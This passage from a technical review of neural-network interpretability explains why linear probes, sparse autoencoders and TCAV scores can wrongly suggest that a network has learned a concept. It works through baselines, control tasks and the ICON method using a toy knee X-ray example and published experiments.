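| Possible cause | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The network does not encode the concept | Change only the concept in the input and test whether the activations change consistently | Walking direction in the later layers of the driving models |
| It encodes the concept non-linearly | Fit a small non-linear probe, and fit the same probe to an untrained copy | Position in a sequence, which some networks encode in concentric rings, according to Lee and colleagues |
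| The probe is in the wrong place | Probe every layer, and keep different regions of the image separate | A truck's blinker in the driving models |
| There are too few labels | Refit on growing subsets and see whether the score is still rising | Eight knee features that Koh and colleagues dropped because they were so rare |
| The labels are noisy | Measure agreement between annotators, or train a network directly on the labels | Knee concepts, where direct training still missed 28% of the variance |
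| The network has a slightly different concept | Examine the largest errors for a pattern | Stockfish's score and the threatened queen |

Whether a probe detects a concept can depend on which activations it is given. Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether probes could identify which of a truck's two blinkers was on. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, probes on the averaged activations of the image encoders scored close to zero. Keeping left and right separate raised the score to about 85% for one model at 5 metres. In the middle of the language model, the score on averaged activations jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two layers. Probing only the averaged encoder activations would therefore have wrongly suggested that the models could not tell the blinkers apart.

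Probing only the last layer can be just as misleading. In AlphaZero, the accuracy of probes for threats and material balance peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts for intermediate steps and then discards them, or converts them to a non-linear form.

A flexible probe can check for non-linear encoding, but its failure is stronger evidence than its success. No layer can contain more information about a concept than the input does, and a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the concept from traces of the raw image. A comparison with the untrained copy is therefore needed to interpret the probe's success.

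These checks can rarely prove that a concept is absent. McGrath and colleagues point out that no score between 0 and 1 marks where a concept becomes present. Changing only the concept in the input is the most direct test, but it requires realistic pairs of images. A simulator can easily remove a pedestrian, but removing a bone spur from an X-ray without altering anything else is much harder.

### Searching for the network's own concepts

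One response to all this is to stop asking whether the network has learned human concepts and look for whatever concepts it has. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few features from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most of the $z_j$ at zero. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Nobody has to choose a concept in advance, but the method assumes that the network itself uses these features and that they are not just a convenient way to compress its activations. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that a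 feature can help to reconstruct an activation without playing any separate part in the computation.

Searching a trained network for new concepts can be useful if researchers test what they find. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new chess concepts in AlphaZero. The researchers checked that each concept was new compared with human games and could be taught to another AI agent, which is a much stricter test than finding a plausible name for the concept. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions to see whether people could understand and apply the concepts.

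Most features of sparse autoencoders are not tested this way, and the standard measures of their quality turn out to be weak, since an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with the right number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the autoencoders reconstructed about 71% of the variance. But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

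Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had partly random components. One version kept the directions $d_j$ fixed at random values. Another kept them close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A third froze the part that decides which inputs activate each feature. The best of these versions scored 0.87 for how well a language model could describe the features, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single feature with a probe, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

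These figures overstate the case somewhat, because they take the best random version separately for each measure. The version that matched ordinary training on editing facts was also not very random. If $r$ is a feature's random starting direction and $f$ is a true feature perpendicular to it, training can move the feature to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true feature. Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the score for editing fell to about 0.55. But the score of 0.69 for predicting concepts came from the version with completely fixed directions, and it is uncomfortably close to 0.72. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of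 the measures and not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

A probe seems to be better than an autoencoder for finding a concept that someone has already chosen. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and tested how well different methods identified these concepts in two language models. Probes clearly outperformed the single best feature of each autoencoder, unless two concepts almost always occurred together in the training sentences. The autoencoders kept the information but spread it across features, so a probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving. A doctor who searched a list of autoencoder features for "bone spur" might therefore find several partial matches and no single feature to ask about.

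## Why a probe can find a concept that training did not teach

A probe can accurately predict bone spurs from a knee network's activations, even on new X-rays, when training has taught the network nothing about spurs. Spurs are visible in the X-ray, and the network's layers may simply preserve that information, as they might with random weights. Or the probe, which is itself a trained model, may have learned to recognise spurs largely on its own.

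### Information that passes through the layers

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all knees have a spur, a doctor who has not seen the X-ray has one bit of uncertainty, and an X-ray that settles the question carries one bit of information about spurs. For a concept $C$, an input $X$ and a layer's activations $h(X)$, the data-processing inequality is

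$$I(C; h(X)) \le I(C; X)$$

Nothing computed from the X-ray can contain more information about spurs than the X-ray itself. Training can only rearrange that information or stop a layer from losing it.

Some networks keep all the information in their input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proved that the language model BERT holds exactly as much information about a word's grammatical category as the sentence itself, assuming only that BERT never produces the same activations for two different inputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, two different texts give identical activations only for an extremely small set of weights. Random initial weights have zero probability of being in that set,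 and gradient descent does not move them into it. The whole text is therefore recoverable in principle from the activations of an untrained model.

Wide random layers preserve information simply because they have enough units to determine the input. Suppose each unit computes $\max(0, w \cdot x)$ with random weights $w$. Each unit with a positive output gives one linear equation about the input, and $n$ independent equations determine $n$ numbers. About half of the units are positive for a typical input, so roughly $2n$ units would be enough for that input, but some inputs activate far fewer. Xie (2026), in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, proved that there is a sharp threshold above which a large random layer distinguishes every pair of inputs. The threshold is about 6.7 units per input number. Most image networks have fewer units per layer than this threshold requires,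 but they only have to distinguish realistic images.

Random layers can also help make information available to a linear probe, which takes more than preserving it. Suppose two activations $a$ and $b$ are 1 if there is a spur on the inner and outer side of the knee, respectively, and 0 otherwise. A linear probe cannot decode "a spur on exactly one side" from $a$ and $b$ alone. If we add one unit, $u = \max(0, a + b - 1)$, then $a + b - 2u$ is 1 if exactly one side has a spur and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on all three activations succeeds. Almost any random unit whose cutoff separates some of the four possible cases from the others would also work.

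*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) treats the general case. The width such a network needs depends more on the geometric size of the data than on the number of dimensions. In one experiment, the number of dimensions the data spanned grew sixteenfold while its geometric size stayed nearly constant, and a first layer of 12 units was enough at every setting.

### What probes find in untrained networks

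Hermann and Lampinen found that random networks preserved colour perfectly. They also tested pictures in which small copies of one letter form a larger letter. A linear classifier using the last convolutional layer of an untrained image network identified both the large and small letters with more than 60% accuracy each, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

They then trained networks to name one of the two letters. The other letter became harder to decode than before training, but probes could still decode it well above chance. A researcher who probed only the trained network would find the irrelevant letter and might conclude that the network had learned it, when training had partly suppressed it. The same can happen to a useful feature. When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour, which was easier to decode from the start, and shape sometimes ended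 up less decodable than in the untrained network. If joint space is easier to read from an X-ray than bone spurs are, training a knee network may well suppress spurs in the same way.

Ravichander and colleagues showed how little a probe's success depends on whether a property is useful. They trained networks on pairs of strings made from the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether both strings began with the same letter. They then inserted the letter c after the first letter of some strings, following a different rule in each of four datasets of 20,000 training examples:

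| Where they inserted c | Is c useful for the task? |
|---|---|
| Into a random half of the strings | No |
| Into first strings that begin with a | Not by itself |
| Into any string that begins with a | Partly |
| Into both strings whenever the answer is "same" | Yes, it gives the answer away |

Probes could tell whether a string contained c well above chance in all four cases, including the one where c was pure noise. Smaller networks retained less information about c but did the task equally well, so spare capacity probably matters. Ravichander and colleagues say the models learn to encode the property incidentally. But training may not explain all of the effect, because an untrained network of the same design could also carry traces of c.

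Their experiments with real sentences gave a similar result. They trained networks on sentences that all had the same tense or the same subject number (singular or plural), and started the word representations at random values to exclude the influence of earlier training. Probes still recovered tense with 61 to 63% accuracy and subject number with 67 to 71%, where guessing gives 50%. Probes scored about the same on networks trained on varied sentences.

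*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain and standard statistics showed activity related to human emotions. The paper compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies of BERT that have random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing at telling positive from negative film reviews, but none differed significantly from probes on the random copies. For grammatical categories, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly from those on the random copies. The film review result is only weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since the probes had only 1,000 sentences and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. But it does show that a probe beating chance by a wide margin is little evidence that the model learned the concept in training.

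Training can also make a large difference to a probe's accuracy. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used a linear probe to test the language model GPT-2 for grammatical categories and got 90% accuracy. The same kind of probe got 39% on a copy with random weights, and always guessing the most common category would get 13%. Probing the random copy was necessary to show that most of the trained model's score depends on its training.

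### "Ambition" before the first layer

A probe can succeed even before a network's layers have done anything. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for abstract concepts such as ambition. They had a language model write 11,854 short texts in pairs with similar sentence structure, one expressing ambition and the other not.

A language model starts by replacing each token (a word or part of a word) with a list of numbers, its input embedding, which does not depend on the surrounding text. A probe on the average of these embeddings in Llama-3-8B detected ambition with 87% accuracy. Probes on the last token's activations in much deeper layers reached about 92%. Most of the performance therefore requires only a rough idea of which words occur, presumably words like "aim" and "reach". The embedding probe used none of the layers that combine words into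 meanings, although the embeddings themselves were learned in training.

Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that the model's representation of ambition is more than a list of words. They ran the probes on 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed ambition. The last token's activations in a middle layer tracked where ambition appeared, while the running average of that layer's activations did not. But averaging over a whole story dilutes each sentence, so the average would fail to track almost any concept. A fairer comparison would average the input embeddings of only the current sentence.

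### When the probe does the learning

A linear probe with enough inputs can fit any labels at all. To separate $n$ examples with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, it is enough to find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$w \cdot h(x_i) + b = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

With $d$ activations, this is $n$ equations in $d + 1$ unknowns. If $n \le d + 1$, a solution exists for every choice of labels, unless the examples lie in a special arrangement. A probe on 4,096 activations can therefore perfectly fit 4,097 labels assigned by coin flip. With twice as many examples, it can still separate half of all possible labellings.

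This is why all 148 probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted, each on 100 images, separated their training examples perfectly. They would have separated randomly labelled images just as well. On new images their average accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing, and some of that accuracy came from features that merely accompany the concept.

Testing on new examples exposes this kind of memorisation only if the examples don't repeat the training data. In language they often do, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe for nouns and verbs can therefore memorise the label for each word.

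Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 categories at random and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always belong to category 17. The network cannot have learned these categories, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them from its own training examples. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

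$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Grammatical category | Random category | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

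The three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large non-linear one could have achieved its score mostly by memorising words. The linear probe also memorised a lot. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and is a popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between saying that a network encodes a property and saying that the probe learns it a "false dichotomy". They argue that if the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain about the property, the best probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. This is correct, but such information is a poor sign of learning because, by the data-processing inequality, the activations can't contain more of it than the input does. They themselves question whether probing makes sense as a science. They propose instead measuring how much more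 the activations reveal about a property than the word's identity does. For grammatical categories, their estimates for BERT exceeded this baseline in only five of eleven languages.

Li and colleagues raise a more practical objection by questioning whether the control task measures only the probe. If it did, the accuracy should not depend on which network supplies the activations. When they repeated the task on GPT-2 with random weights, however, accuracy fell from 70% to 46% for a non-linear probe and from 49% to 36% for a linear one. A probe can memorise a category for "dog" only if it can tell from the activations that the word is "dog", and this was evidently easier in the trained model.

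Selectivity is lower for a layer that encodes word identity clearly. This complicates one of Hewitt and Liang's comparisons, in which ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity. They acknowledge that word identity may be more accessible to probes in the first layer. Selectivity is more useful for choosing between probes on the same layer than for comparing layers.

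Selectivity can still mislead. Li and colleagues also tested a different kind of probe, which trains a prefix of artificial tokens and reads the answer from GPT-2's output. It had the lowest selectivity of their three probes, which suggests that it learned much of the task itself. But on the random model it scored 13%, barely better than always guessing the most common category. The prefix apparently needed the trained layers even to memorise random categories.

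### Baselines for a claim of learning

A claim that a network has learned a concept needs at least three comparisons with the same type of probe: one trained on shuffled labels, one on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, and one on the raw input.

Shuffling the labels takes little effort and catches mistakes in the experiment, such as images that appear in both the training and test data, but it reveals very little about the network. A probe trained on random labels should score about 50% on a balanced, correctly labelled test set no matter how much it can learn. Abdelwahab and colleagues saw accuracy drop to about 50% when they shuffled the labels for their ambition probes, but this does not establish their conclusion that the probes were not learning the concept themselves. Hewitt and Liang's consistent random labels are a much stricter check when the same items recur in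 the test data, as words do.

The untrained copy is the most direct check on what training contributed, but one copy is not really enough, since random weights vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes probing $B$ random copies and computing

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

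An untrained copy can also be too easy to beat, because random layers may damage information that was readily available in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an example in which probes predict the coordinates of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variance using a language model's input embeddings, but only 38% after those embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. A trained network that passed the embeddings on unchanged would beat the random layers by 7 percentage points without computing anything about geography. The trained score should therefore exceed the better of the two baselines:

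$$\text{gain from training} = s_{\text{trained}} - \max(s_{\text{untrained}},\, s_{\text{input}})$$

Barez and colleagues likewise recommend using control tasks and random representations as baselines, and removing a decodable property to see whether the network uses it.

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, ran all three comparisons on SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules step by step. Its training had rewarded it for drug-likeness, a standard score that chemists compute from a molecule's structure. Linear probes for drug-likeness gave these results on 32,054 molecules:

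| Input to the probe | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Activations of the trained network | 0.586 |
| Activations of an untrained copy | 0.581 |
| Standard chemical descriptors, without any network | 0.612 |
| Activations of the trained network, with shuffled labels | Chance level |

On the original test, training improved the score by at most 0.036 for any of the eleven properties they probed. Without that comparison, the first row might suggest that the network had learned some chemistry. The comparison with descriptors could also have misled them. On molecules with unfamiliar core structures, the descriptors' score fell to 0.568 while the trained network's score barely changed, which seemed to give the network an advantage. They did not repeat the untrained comparison on these harder molecules, and they used only one set of random weights.

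Still, training changed SynFlowNet, since the trained network generates molecules with high drug-likeness and the untrained one cannot. These probes could not detect whatever the network learned about drug-likeness. A gain of zero therefore means that the probe found no evidence of learning, but it does not show that the network learned nothing.

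## When a correlated feature stands in for the concept

The toy network with two activations shows how a stand-in feature can make both a probe's result and a TCAV score misleading. $h_1$ is +1 for a narrowed joint and −1 otherwise, $h_2$ is +1 for a left knee and −1 for a right one, and the output for "severe" is $3h_1$. Neither activation responds to bone spurs. Suppose an analyst tests the concept "bone spur" on a probing dataset in which 80% of knees with spurs and 20% of knees without them have narrowed joints.

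If both sets contain equal numbers of left and right knees, the positive examples average $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ on $h_1$ and the negative examples average −0.6. The difference of means is

$$(0.6, 0) - (-0.6, 0) = (1.2, 0)$$

After scaling, this is $(1, 0)$, the same as the vector for "narrowed". A probe along this vector predicts a spur whenever the joint is narrowed, and is right 80% of the time. The slope is 3 for every X-ray, so the TCAV score is 1, even though the output would not change if a spur appeared.

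Repeating the calculation does not expose the error, even if the analyst draws new knees for both sets each time. With 30 positives and 500 negatives, the first component has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so 1.2 lies eight standard deviations above zero and practically every run gives a score of 1.

A weaker correlation lowers the probe's accuracy but not the TCAV score. If spurs and narrowing agree in a fraction $q$ of the knees, the probe is right with probability $q$ and the vector's first component is $2(2q - 1)$. At $q = 0.6$ the probe is barely useful, but with large enough samples the scaled vector is still about $(1, 0)$ and the score is 1.

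In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) produced the same pattern in a language model. They trained the model to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words such as "never" and "nobody". They then probed it for negation words. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probing dataset, the probe was about 50% accurate, so the model had no usable feature for negation. The probe's accuracy rose as the two labels agreed more often, because it could predict negation from contradiction.

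They also prove that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the concept's own feature would be enough. Suppose we add an activation $h_3$ that is positive when there is a spur and negative when there isn't. In faint X-rays, $h_3$ is ±0.5, and spurs and narrowing are either both present or both absent. In clear X-rays, $h_3$ is ±2, and exactly one of the two is present. A probe on $h_3$ alone classifies every knee correctly, with a distance of 0.5 between the boundary and the nearest example. A probe with weights of 0.6 on $h_1$ and 0.8 on $h_3$ is also always correct, and its distance is 1. A support vector machine maximises this distance, so it returns the second probe. If the output is still $3h_1$, the slope along that probe's vector is 1.8 and the TCAV score for spurs is 1. This explanation is false because the output doesn't depend on $h_3$, even though the network encodes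 spurs and the probe classifies them perfectly.

The difference of means is the variant least affected by sampling noise, but it is even more vulnerable to correlated features. If $h_3$ is exactly ±1 and agrees with $h_1$ in 80% of knees, the difference of means on $(h_1, h_3)$ is $(1.2, 2)$, whereas a support vector machine returns $(0, 1)$, because the knees where the two disagree rule out any weight on $h_1$. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observed a related effect in an image network. More examples improved the classifiers but not the difference of means, because a few counterexamples barely move an average.

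### Vectors fitted without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy could come from features that merely accompany the concept. They repeated the following steps for each of their 148 concepts, all of them objects such as horses and cars:

1. Fit a probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
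3. Fit a second probe that treats those 50 mistakes as the positive examples.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which do contain horses.

The second probe was trained without any horses, yet probes of this kind averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Guessing gives 50%, so their improvement over chance was about three quarters of the ordinary probes' improvement. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same rooms.

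Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute much of the ordinary probes' accuracy to spurious correlations. Their experiment probably overstates this a little, because the first probe was used to choose the examples for the second. Selecting images that score highly along a vector tends to produce a new vector that points the same way, whatever the first one represents. Some mistakes may also be near misses, such as a cow with horse-like legs, since a probe that responds to legs has learned part of the concept. But pictures of what the vectors respond to support the general conclusion. The vector for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and several vectors for "building" responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign of sky.

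In a more direct test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut out each object, placed it on a random background image that did not contain the concept, and measured the probe's accuracy again. Because a linear probe's score is a sum over positions in the image, they could also calculate what share of the positive contributions fell inside the object's outline.

| Type of probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Positive evidence on the object |
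|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Fitted to outlines of the object | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Ordinary classifier, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Fitted to outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The ordinary classifier loses most of its advantage over guessing when the background changes. Some of that loss may come from the artificial images, since even probes fitted to the object's outline reach only about 60%. The last column is harder to judge without knowing how much of each image the object fills, which can be as little as 1%.

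Their third measure tests whether changes that preserve the concept, such as flipping the image or adding noise, leave the probe's score alone. If $\Delta h$ is the resulting change in activations and $v$ has length one, the robustness is

$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v \cdot \Delta h|}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert}$$

A high value on this measure does not show that a vector represents anything. Ordinary classifiers score 0.94 for new backgrounds and 0.98 or more for the other changes, but in a layer with 100,000 activations, a random direction would score about 0.997 because it is nearly perpendicular to any given change. The measure can help to compare probes that already detect the concept.

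The vectors did partly capture their concepts. Moving activations along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for most unrelated classes.

### An artifact missing from the training data

The false-positive experiment does not show what the network itself encodes. Rane and colleagues addressed this by training a skin-cancer classifier on images without the microscope artifact. To audit the classifier, they created nine sets of images with the artifact in 10 to 90% of the melanoma images, so that its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier stayed the same throughout, so a measure of what it had learned should not have changed.

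In the last two layers, the linear probe's score for the microscope artifact rose with the artifact's correlation with melanoma and reached 12%. Rane and colleagues rescaled the scores of nine artifacts and nine diagnoses to add up to 100%, so an equal split would give each 5.6%. TCAV scores were high throughout and drifted without a clear pattern, whether the concept vectors came from classifiers or from differences of means. The classifier encodes melanoma, and the artifact appeared only in melanoma images, so melanoma could stand in for the artifact.

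In a second test, Rane and colleagues took a classifier that had learned to rely somewhat on the microscope artifact and added timestamps to some of the images containing that artifact. No training image had a timestamp. The score based on differences of means stayed near 9%, while the score based on classifiers varied between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets.

Their method, ICON, gave the unfamiliar artifact less than 1% in both tests. A method that always returned zero would also pass, so they trained nine more classifiers on data in which 10 to 90% of the melanoma images had the microscope artifact. ICON's figure for the microscope artifact at the output rose from about 0 to 43% across the ten classifiers.

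Rane and colleagues set the correct answer to zero because the network could not have learned to rely on an artifact missing from its training data. This assumes that the artifact had no effect, but an unfamiliar object can still disturb a network's activations. Comparing the same images with and without the artifact would show whether it did.

### How ICON divides up a layer

A probe measures how well the activations predict one concept. ICON instead measures, in two stages, how much of the variation in the activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome.

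The first stage is partial least squares, with the outcome included as one of the concepts. It finds a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. It then subtracts what this pair explains and searches for another, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

The second stage shares out the variance of each activation sum. ICON regresses it on the concepts one at a time, beginning with the concept that has the largest weight in the pair. Each later concept gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. The resulting shares satisfy

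$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

where $\text{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share of the layer's variance credited to concept $c_k$ and $\sigma^2$ is the share that no listed concept explains.

In the toy network, each activation accounts for half of the layer's variance, and spurs have a correlation of 0.6 with narrowing. Suppose the analyst lists only "narrowed" and "bone spur", leaving out the outcome for simplicity. The first pair singles out $h_1$. "Narrowed" has the larger weight and explains all of $h_1$, so it gets 0.5 and "bone spur" gets 0. The other 0.5 is unexplained because the analyst didn't list "left knee". A separate regression for "bone spur" would have given it $0.6^2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$.

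If the analyst in this example forgets to list "narrowed", ICON gives spurs the same false 0.18. Including the outcome helps somewhat, because the grade can account for much of the variance due to joint space. But ICON cannot control for an unlabelled stand-in feature unless something on the list tracks that feature more closely than the concept does.

ICON's rule of giving shared variance to the strongest concept is also a convention. When two correlated concepts both shape the activations, the data cannot determine how to divide their overlap, and the rule will give the weaker concept too little. Rane and colleagues chose the rule to reduce false alarms, which makes sense when screening a long list of concepts for shortcuts, but it is less suitable for proving that a weaker concept is absent.

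They measured ICON's accuracy on simulated images, where they could calculate each concept's true share by varying it in the program that generates the images. They trained 90 networks and drew from a pool of 100 concepts, 85 of which had no effect on the image. Each audit used 500 images and 30 concepts. The error is the share of total importance that a method assigns to the wrong variables:

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven alternatives |
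|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a real one rose from 0 to 0.6, the linear probe's score for the irrelevant concept grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's grew by a factor of at most 1.2. In the last hidden layer, the closest alternative to ICON measures how much worse a regression gets when one concept is removed. That method needed about 5,000 images to match the accuracy ICON reached with about 250.

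These results are strong, but ICON's developers designed the comparison. The correct answers are shares of variance, which ICON calculates and probes and TCAV do not. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in scale contributes to those methods' errors. ICON also misplaces between a fifth and a third of the importance in the hidden layers.

Two brain-scan networks provide more independent support. In one that predicts age, the probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age itself, presumably because older people are more likely to have retired. ICON assigned it almost no importance. A statistical test found no significant link between employment and the predictions after controlling for age and seven other concepts. The test detected links with three concepts, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age, although each explained less than 1% of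 the variance.

The other network identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance.

Like probes, ICON assumes that concepts are encoded linearly. The unexplained share therefore includes any concept encoded nonlinearly, as well as every concept missing from the list. In the skin-cancer classifiers, that share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer, so the scores described only a small part of what those layers encode.

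### How the negative examples change the concept

People usually think of the positive examples as defining a concept, but the negative examples matter just as much. In their 2025 paper, Schnoor and colleagues show that the expected difference-of-means vector is

$$E[v] = \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation in the population from which one set comes. They call the choice of negatives "rather arbitrary".

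In the toy network, changing only the negatives can reverse the result. The knees with spurs average 0.6 on $h_1$. If the negatives are ordinary knees without spurs, they average −0.6, and the TCAV score is 1. If the analyst instead uses only narrowed knees without spurs, to get a harder contrast, the negatives average 1, the difference becomes $(-0.4, 0)$, and the score is 0.

Schnoor and colleagues also built an attack that alters a vector so that the slopes for chosen classes move towards a chosen sign. The scores can therefore be manipulated, but the attack is a worst case and does not show how much the scores would differ between reasonable choices of negatives.

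Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found a practical example in another skin-cancer network. They tested medical concepts such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The concept classifiers reached only 50 to 65% accuracy when the negatives were random skin images, and 60 to 75% when the negatives were images that experts had labelled as lacking any such vessels. But with the expert-labelled negatives, the vectors for "regular" and "irregular" vessels, which should be opposites, became more similar to each other than to the vectors for almost any other concept.

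Nicolson and colleagues attribute this similarity to the shared negatives and conclude that the vectors do not represent their labels. The similarity is to be expected, because both kinds of image have visible vessels and the negatives do not. A vector for "irregular" would need regular vessels as its negative examples. The TCAV scores did little to reveal the problem, since they were similar for both sets of negatives, fairly consistent across layers, and medically plausible, with irregular features raising the score for malignancy.

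### Shared directions, layers and positions

Nicolson and colleagues studied correlated concepts under more controlled conditions, using generated images of coloured and textured shapes. When colour and shape varied independently, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When every triangle was red and nothing else was, the two vectors were almost the same.

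The second case was enough to produce a misleading explanation. The class "striped triangle" depends only on stripes and shape, but "red" also got a high TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues argue that the network probably did not use colour, because it correctly classified every striped triangle in the test images. This is weak evidence, because only triangles were red, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. A red striped square, which the dataset did not contain, would have been a better test.

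A concept's score can also change sign between layers. For one class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although its probes were over 93% accurate in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0, where the layers split evenly between positive and negative, to 1, where they all agree. Agreement averaged 0.84 for the generated images and 0.87 for a network trained on photographs, but 23% and 14% of the individual values, respectively, were 0.5 or lower.

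Some disagreement between layers is unavoidable. Vectors in two layers can provably have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly each time the first vector is added, and ordinary networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. Testing several layers is still worthwhile, because a contradiction between them shows that one score is not enough. Agreement is less informative, since "bone spur" would score 1 in every layer that encodes joint space in the same way.

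Position can also stand in for a concept. Nicolson and colleagues fitted one vector to stripes on the left of an image and another to stripes on the right. For a class defined by striped triangles on the left, the left vector scored high, while the right vector often did not differ significantly from random vectors. This sensitivity to position is useful when the analyst wants to study position, but it is a problem when the positive examples happen to show the concept in one place. In the skin-cancer network, the vector for "dark borders" relied mostly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the examples improved the vector's accuracy, although it still relied on some parts of the image more than others.

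### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The concept accompanies a known class or concept | Balance the sets, fit within one class, or use ICON | Labels for the other class or concept |
| The concept usually appears against a certain background | Fit the probe to the object's outline, or replace backgrounds | A concept with a definite location |
| The examples show the concept in one place | Flip the images, or use the same weights at every position | A concept that does not depend on position |
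| The negatives differ from the positives in several ways | Choose negatives that lack only the concept | A clear idea of the intended contrast |
| Vectors for two encoded concepts overlap | Make the vectors perpendicular | A separate direction for each concept |
| The correlated feature is unknown | Compare pairs that differ only in the concept | Realistic pairs |

Balancing works well in the toy network. If half of the knees in each set are narrowed, the expected difference of means is zero and the probe is about 50% accurate, as it should be for a concept the network does not encode. But the analyst must not go on to compute a TCAV score, because chance imbalances can still make it 0 or 1.

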